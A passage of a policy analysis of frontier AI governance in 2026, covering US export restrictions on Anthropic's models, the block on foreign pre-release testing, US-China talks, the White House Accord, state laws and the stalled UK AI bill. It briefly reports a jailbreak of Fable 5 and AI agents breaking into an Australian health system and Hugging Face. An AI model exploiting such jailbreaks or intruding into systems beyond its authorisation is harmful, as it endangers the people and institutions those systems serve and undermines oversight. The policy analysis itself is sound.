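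Pax Silica's members worry that an adversary might cut off their supplies or acquire their technology, whereas governments at Bletchley and Seoul worried about what a model might do. A government can reasonably care about both dangers, but securing chip supplies does not show whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a repost of the announcement. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands were not among them. The signatories affirmed that economic security is fundamental to national security and resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover these subjects:

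- "pro-innovation" policy frameworks
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The first group could draw the coalition into regulation, on which its members differ considerably. The last group could address risks from the models themselves, if its members want it to.

The funding is less certain. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the minor news site Bureaucracy Times, describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how Washington would pay for and monitor them. This evidence is too weak to treat either as a firm commitment.

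### The export program and the technology deals

The American AI Exports Program, which Kratsios promoted in New Delhi, began with an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order does not give the buyer's government a role in testing models before release.

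The United States also signed bilateral Technology Prosperity Deals, with the UK in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea the following month. The UK deal is a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It came closest to the older safety agenda because it included cooperation between UK AISI and CAISI on understanding the most advanced models. But the United States suspended work on it in December 2025, reportedly out of frustration with wider trade talks. The disputes in those talks included British food standards and the UK's digital services tax. Whether or not the work later resumed, the deal did not protect UK AISI from the restrictions of 2026.

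Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November 2026, when he told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States and announced penalties for those that try, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. Kratsios had promised in New Delhi that American firms would build infrastructure in the buyers' own countries. If Trump meant his remark literally, part of that offer is no longer available. Trump often speaks more broadly than his officials act, so the remark is weak evidence of a settled policy, but an ally deciding whether to rely on American infrastructure would have to take it seriously.

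### The draft letter about WAICO

In July 2026 China established the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. According to AI Central, WAICO covers governance standards, regulatory coordination and help for countries that lack skills and computing power.

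A month later, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Outlook India, the department warned in the draft that they could not combine Pax Silica with overlapping initiatives whose demands were at odds with Washington's. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it added, without naming China.

There is no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when it would be sent or whether the wording would change, and the department refused to comment on leaked documents. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) still described the letter as unsent on 17 August. The draft therefore shows what some American officials wanted to tell their partners, but not that any partner received an ultimatum.

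Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It became Pax Silica's first Central Asian member on 25 June 2026 and a founding member of WAICO the next month. It has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, and Reuters reported alarm in Washington over its decision to join WAICO.

An unnamed US official quoted in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) defended making partners choose. The official found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China designed to advance "a competing vision for AI". This is a fair concern if Pax Silica members share sensitive technology or plan export controls together, since each would want to know where the others' loyalties lie.

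But AI Central points out that one body deals with physical supplies and the other with governance, so a country can join both without formal contradiction. The official's case is also weaker because, going by the reported totals, at least 11 of the draft's 35 addressees had not joined Pax Silica and had signed only a symbolic text. The problem was also small. A person familiar with the US position said the minimal overlap showed that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China's initiative. China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests".

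### The export order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos 5 because it can find and exploit software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that route risky requests on cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report appears in Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic would need a licence before it gave either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that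 person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance.

The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, as Dasgupta (2026) notes in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*. The Commerce Department uses these rules to control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The rules also cover "deemed exports", so showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Lutnick cited powers over civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he applied the licence requirement to every country, so even a British hospital needed permission.

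The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it did so that evening. Americans lost access too, although the order did not restrict them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and the public explanation comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* quotes the company as saying that the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and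 the government published no evidence that could be used to check its account.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. That vetting was voluntary, which may be why officials turned to export law to stop a model that was already out.

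Anthropic's staff met officials over the following days. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. There is no public evidence that the June order had a political motive, though the dispute gives some reason to suspect one. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding".

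The order seems to have helped Chinese competitors. AI Central reports that on OpenRouter, a service through which companies reach many models, Chinese models' share of American firms' use rose from about 11 per cent before February to over 30 per cent each week, peaking at 46 per cent. The order cannot explain the whole rise, because the comparison starts four months before it and Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the best American ones, though one start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the ban. The OpenRouter figures cover American firms, but foreign customers, whom Lutnick had targeted, had at least as much reason to look for another supplier.

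### The block on testing abroad

The second restriction covered unreleased models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. The most prominent of these was UK AISI, which Bloomberg calls the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models.

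No one has published an order or cited a law behind the block. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes the block as a request to developers, while Bloomberg calls it a policy that required White House approval. The difference may not have mattered much to the companies. After June, Anthropic knew that the Commerce Department could shut down a product within hours, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

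Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Bloomberg reported that the company gave UK AISI no explanation. That month, Miliband told the UN Security Council how closely the institute worked with Washington.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI had resumed testing, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The public evidence for the reversal comes from British sources, as Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

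It is unclear how far the reversal goes. Google, which makes Gemini 4 Argon, was not one of the two companies named in Bloomberg's report of the block. Narayan said he was confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but he did not say it had received Mythos 5.1, or indicate that Washington had also lifted the block for institutes in Japan, Canada, France or elsewhere. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

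### Security and the allies' need to see the models

The security case for some control is serious. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview, the forerunner of the two models in the June order, had found severe vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. An intelligence service with such a tool could break into many systems before their owners fixed them. Each additional user or institution with access is also another target for theft. A government that discovers a dangerous flaw after release may have only hours to limit the damage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added a strategic argument in November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

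These arguments justify a power to stop a release quickly, but they only weakly support the June order, which banned only foreigners from using Fable 5. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and Americans could have kept access if Anthropic had been able to separate them from other users. A ban on foreigners makes more sense if the worry is foreign intelligence services. Washington could then have exempted close allies, as it does in many other export controls.

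The security case for the block on testing is weaker still. A government institute has a small staff whom its own state can vet, and it looks for exactly the flaws that worried the Commerce Department. Evaluators often need a version of the model with some safeguards switched off, and a leak of that version would be especially damaging. That is a reason for strict conditions on how an institute stores and uses a model, but Washington had worked with UK AISI since 2023, and nobody has publicly accused the institute of a leak.

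It is reasonable for the government of the country where a model is built to check it first, and Washington might say that this is all it wanted. But the US framework allows up to a month of vetting before release. If American officials use most of that month, an ally that has to wait its turn gets almost no time to test the model or prepare its own defences.

The allies answer that they cannot manage the risks of models they are not allowed to see, and events in 2026 support them. A model can harm a country that has no access to it, because attackers and runaway agents cross borders. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health system took months to detect and disclose, according to Neal Swaelens of the security company Manifold Security, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Governments also need frontier models for defence. Narayan said two British government pilot projects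 had used them to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

Early access would give an ally time to warn hospitals, banks and power companies about what attackers will soon be able to do. It would also let the ally judge the danger for itself. In June, foreign governments had only Anthropic's account and an unexplained letter from Lutnick. Early access still has limits, since UK AISI cannot stop a release, and seeing a model in advance would not have told Australia that an agent was inside its network.

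Few allies could do without American models. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) found that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, that Europe hosted only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that European governments had limited awareness of frontier progress. It warned of a choice between deep dependence on foreign systems and being left behind. The research ended in November 2025, before either restriction, and concerned a future with much more capable AI, but the events of 2026 suggest that dependence is already a practical problem. Membership of Pax Silica did not protect allies from it. When Kazakhstan joined on 25 June, the Commerce Department had been barring citizens of every other member from Anthropic's two best models for 13 days.

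### The dialogue with China

While Washington was restricting its allies' access to frontier models, it was also opening talks on AI with Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up the dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

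*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments describing the result in nearly the same words. Both said they would exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House called the exchange the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council expected it in November.

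Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US aimed to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the American and Chinese systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. He did not offer China access to an American model, and sharing methods is much less sensitive than sharing models. Still, the UK had regained the ability to carry out such tests just a month earlier, after its officials lobbied for weeks to resume work they had been doing with American companies for years.

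Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only a "major military operation". An armed drone choosing a target would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second. The agreement has a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

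The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the two governments agreed.

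Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details or date. This was a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

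The United States and China have good reasons to talk without other countries. They host most large-scale AI computing, according to the UN panel's figures, so their governments can reach most of the developers that matter. A hotline between two capitals is also faster than a committee. Washington could fairly add that the draft letter warned partners against joining China's organisation, which is different from talking to China. An agreement that lowers the risk of an AI-driven military crisis would benefit allies too.

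The allies have no seat in the US-China dialogue, and neither government promised in its announcement to pass warnings on to them. Trump met several allies in Manila on his way to China, yet he presented the guardrails as a matter for himself and Xi. As announced, the channel would not have given Australia a warning about the OpenAI agent in its health system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which several of those allies would also attend.

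## US federal policy and state laws

Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for frontier developers, so Trump's joint guardrails with Xi would have no basis in domestic statute. Companies that release frontier models in the United States have voluntary arrangements with the federal government and, since January 2026, legal duties under the laws of individual states. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override these state laws, although people use "the US framework" to refer to both the state laws and the federal arrangements.

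### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor each model during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
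2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called this "self-policing", and no court or regulator can enforce the Accord itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might have a case against a company that advertised safeguards it did not have, but only over the false claim.

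The Accord brought in Meta and xAI, neither of which has filed a report under the OECD's framework. Its provisions for an outside auditor and a board committee also go beyond what developers promised at Seoul. But the text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, contains no promise like the one made at Seoul to hold back a model if a company cannot keep its risks below a threshold. The signatories wrote only that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

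On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to consult companies and the public and report on AI's risks and opportunities. As Crowell & Moring describe it, the Force places no duty on companies.

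Federal testing before release is voluntary too. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta published in August 2026. In June, the federal government used export law to compel Anthropic to act, but that law lets it restrict access to a model, not dictate how a company manages its risks.

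### How California's SB 53 works

In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which is mainly a disclosure law for developers. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

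SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full set of duties applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed the computing threshold in Biden's revoked order. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning roughly that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack with little human control, or by escaping its developer's control. A developer has to do the following:

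1. **Publish a safety framework.** The developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must follow this framework and review it every year.
2. **Publish a transparency report with each new model.** The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of the risk assessments, and whether outside evaluators took part. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security.
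3. **Report critical safety incidents.** These reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days in most cases and much faster if someone's life is in imminent danger.
4. **Protect whistleblowers.** The developer must not punish employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. It must tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

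California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The law is still an important change from the Seoul commitments, under which each developer judged its own compliance, because a developer that breaks its published framework now violates state law.

The developer still decides most of what goes into the framework. Precise promises give the attorney general more to enforce than vague ones, so the law may encourage developers to be vague. The law also gives officials no power to stop a release. CSIS found that in July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. The developer now only has to disclose whether it used one.

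### What New York, Illinois and California added

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. The original bill would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too great a risk. Legislators removed that rule, along with outside evaluations and whistleblower protection, and brought the rest close to SB 53. CSIS calls the loss of whistleblower protection a missed opportunity.

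RAISE mainly adds a 72-hour deadline for developers to report incidents and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which lawmakers approved in 2026. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year. Auditors must report any failure to comply and can face penalties if they neglect their duties. CSIS worries that these penalties could scare off independent researchers, who do much of the outside testing today, and leave fewer evaluators. That risk is real for a small non-profit, but without some liability, an auditor who depends on a developer's fees would have little reason to report bad news.

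In October 2026, California Governor Newsom signed laws that, according to Crowell & Moring, create a process for validating AI auditors. Of the two bills on the subject, SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return, and AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of auditors with a way to file complaints about them. Validation could help developers find credible auditors, but SB 53 still lets developers decide whether to hire one.

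### How close the states are to Europe

CSIS compared six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine required developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' dangers. Nearly all also required them to protect their models from theft.

The EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws. The EU's heaviest duties start at a tenth of the computing threshold in SB 53, and European officials can extend them to smaller models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above only the European one. Many developers do not disclose how much computing they use, so both counts are probably too low. The EU also covers harms that the states leave out,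 such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Illinois may be stricter on outside checks, however, because the EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from them if their model resembles one already considered safe or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

CSIS attributes the four shared duties to a common source and an overlapping group of people. This is more convincing than the view, which a critic of the state laws might take, that the duties are indirectly imported European regulation. The American threshold comes from Biden's order, which the EU's negotiators also used as a reference, and many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on the code and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB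 1047. Largely the same companies commented on the drafts.

Legislators kept the duties that matched what leading developers already did and dropped most of those that industry opposed. The resemblance between the two sets of rules therefore shows that a large developer can comply with both without much new work, but not that the rules are strong enough. In a rating by the non-profit SaferAI, cited by CSIS, the best company scored only 34 per cent for the maturity of its risk management. None of the three states' laws retains the Seoul promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, no authority could have compelled it to do so.

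### The attempts to override state law

Congress normally decides on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then used his own powers. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires nothing of AI companies. It puts pressure on the states in several ways:

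- A task force in the Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies may attach similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC explains when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

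The last of these hardly affects SB 53, which does not tell developers what their models may output. The disclosure standard threatens SB 53 more directly, as does an instruction to the Commerce Department to look for laws that force companies to publish information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override state rules on child safety or the states' own use of AI.

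The FTC voted in July 2026 to seek comments on its proposed statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling by late November.

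Political pressure seems to have worked better. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with a milder one after xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A House committee approved it unanimously, but it died in the Senate after the White House told the majority leader it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Despite opposing the White House on AI, Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

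### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have tried to combine preemption with real federal duties. Their discussion draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, is narrower. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tier below:

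| Tier | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

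The annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough, which addresses the main weakness of SB 53. It would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but reasonable experts could disagree widely about whether a model meets that standard. Developers would pay their auditors, but *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026) forbids them to make payment depend on the result.

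Violations of these duties could cost up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opted in, though a federal lawsuit would pause a state's case.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He would have to give written reasons, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would make an unexplained letter like the one Anthropic received in June harder to justify, unless the government cited other grounds, such as foreign espionage.

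In return, states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, although a court might have to decide whether "new" includes existing laws.

The bill was still in committee in September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. An outline she released on 19 November replaces the ban on state duties with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majority in the new Senate at 56 to 44. That is four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto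 whatever passed.

### One standard or several

In his order, Trump argues for a single standard because fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, especially for start-ups, and because some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the CCIA's own assumptions, and the estimate covers state AI laws in general.

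The argument about start-ups is weak against SB 53 and RAISE, because their main duties apply only to companies with very large revenues. Keith (2026) reports a better example of conflicting rules in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while also limiting the personal data they could use to do it. That example concerns online safety, and Keith does not report him naming a conflict between frontier AI laws.

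The states reply that they acted because Congress did not, and that a freeze could prevent them from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had warned that companies would use a three-year freeze to get state measures struck down in court. The states' laws have also become more similar with each new draft, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork, though Illinois's mandatory audits are a real difference.

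The two sides are closer on frontier AI than on most other subjects. Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks SB 53 covers. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Keith reports that Fiefia was not confident Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a common standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections.

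Floor preemption would satisfy the states better than industry, since developers could still face stricter rules in Illinois than elsewhere. It would also require a way to decide which law is stricter. California's SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. But SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, whom the summary of the July bill does not mention. A court comparing the laws clause by clause could keep California's whistleblower protection and discard its deadline, while a court comparing them as a whole would have to keep or discard both.

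## The United Kingdom: a delayed AI bill and the powers proposed in 2026

The United Kingdom, like the United States, has no national law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and it has enough seats in the House of Commons to pass most bills it wants. But by early December 2026 it had not introduced an AI bill. Ministers were instead adding a clause on AI agents to a cybersecurity bill, spending more on UK AISI and asking other governments for an international agreement.

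### From the pledge to a King's Speech without a bill

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had set out a fairly demanding plan in February 2024. According to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, he wanted a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data with the government, tell it whether they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight. The code would have turned much of what developers had offered at Bletchley into law.

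Labour's promise soon became vaguer. In its manifesto, the party pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, Labour promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this version somewhat more tentative. Bird & Bird found no explanation of the planned requirements in the speech or its briefing notes.

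Ministers first had a short bill in mind. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that it would have covered large language models and required companies to submit them for evaluation. This would have removed UK AISI's main limitation, which is that it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

In June 2025 Kyle delayed the bill. According to a Guardian report relayed by Tech Monitor, he now wanted the bill to cover copyright as well as safety, and would introduce it in the next session of Parliament. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which the Guardian's sources thought might come in May 2026.

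On 13 May 2026 the government announced bills on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity, facial recognition and several other digital subjects, but none on AI. By then California's SB 53 had been in force for more than four months.

### Why the bill did not come

Observers might blame the bill's delay on a shortage of parliamentary time, the copyright dispute, a preference for growth over regulation, or a wish to stay close to Washington.

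Lack of time is the weakest of these explanations. The government found room for bills on facial recognition and police reform, so it left AI out because other things mattered more to it. It had the votes, defeating one attempt to amend the cybersecurity bill that June by 255 to 77, but it may have lacked political strength. Jones describes Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as facing his sternest political test in the week of the speech, and Andy Burnham had replaced him by the autumn. A prime minister in that position has good reason to avoid a fight between AI companies and the creative industries.

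Copyright explains the 2025 postponement better. Kyle had started with the fairly narrow question of whether developers must submit their models for testing. He then tied it to the much more contested question of what developers may do with other people's books, music and pictures. But the government could have separated the two again.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister under Burnham, argued at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

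Lawyers quoted by Breese dispute Narayan's reading of the law. John Buyers, of the firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train a model in Britain on its own material or on material it has licensed. If it uses anything else, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind an image generator, shows another limit of the law. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

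Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would only cover models built in Britain. The agents that got into Hugging Face and the Australian health database came from an American company. Labour's manifesto had promised rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Most of those developers train their models abroad, and copyright law does not require them to test a model or report an accident.

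The role of growth policy is harder to judge, because ministers appeal to growth whatever they do. One worry is that developers will release their models late, or not at all, in countries with demanding rules. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain has no AI act, so its figure must have other causes, which probably explain a good part of the EU's figure too. The worry is reasonable, but these figures are weak evidence against a narrow bill.

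The case that Washington influenced the delay rests mostly on timing. The UK declined to sign the Paris statement weeks after Trump returned to office, and Kyle postponed the bill four months after that. A law forcing American companies to submit their models would have invited complaints like Vance's about European regulation. But a minister who wanted to please Washington would have been unlikely to add copyright to the bill, because that gave American developers more to fear. On the other hand, even a broad bill doesn't affect those developers if it is never introduced.

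Copyright probably accounts for much of the first delay. Caution about growth and caution about Washington are both plausible reasons for the omission in 2026, but they are hard to tell apart because either would have led to the same decision. The temporary US block on foreign testing has since made the choice harder. If British law had required Anthropic to submit its model for testing, the company could not have complied with both that law and the American instruction, and it might have kept the model out of Britain.

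### Attempts to put AI into the cybersecurity bill

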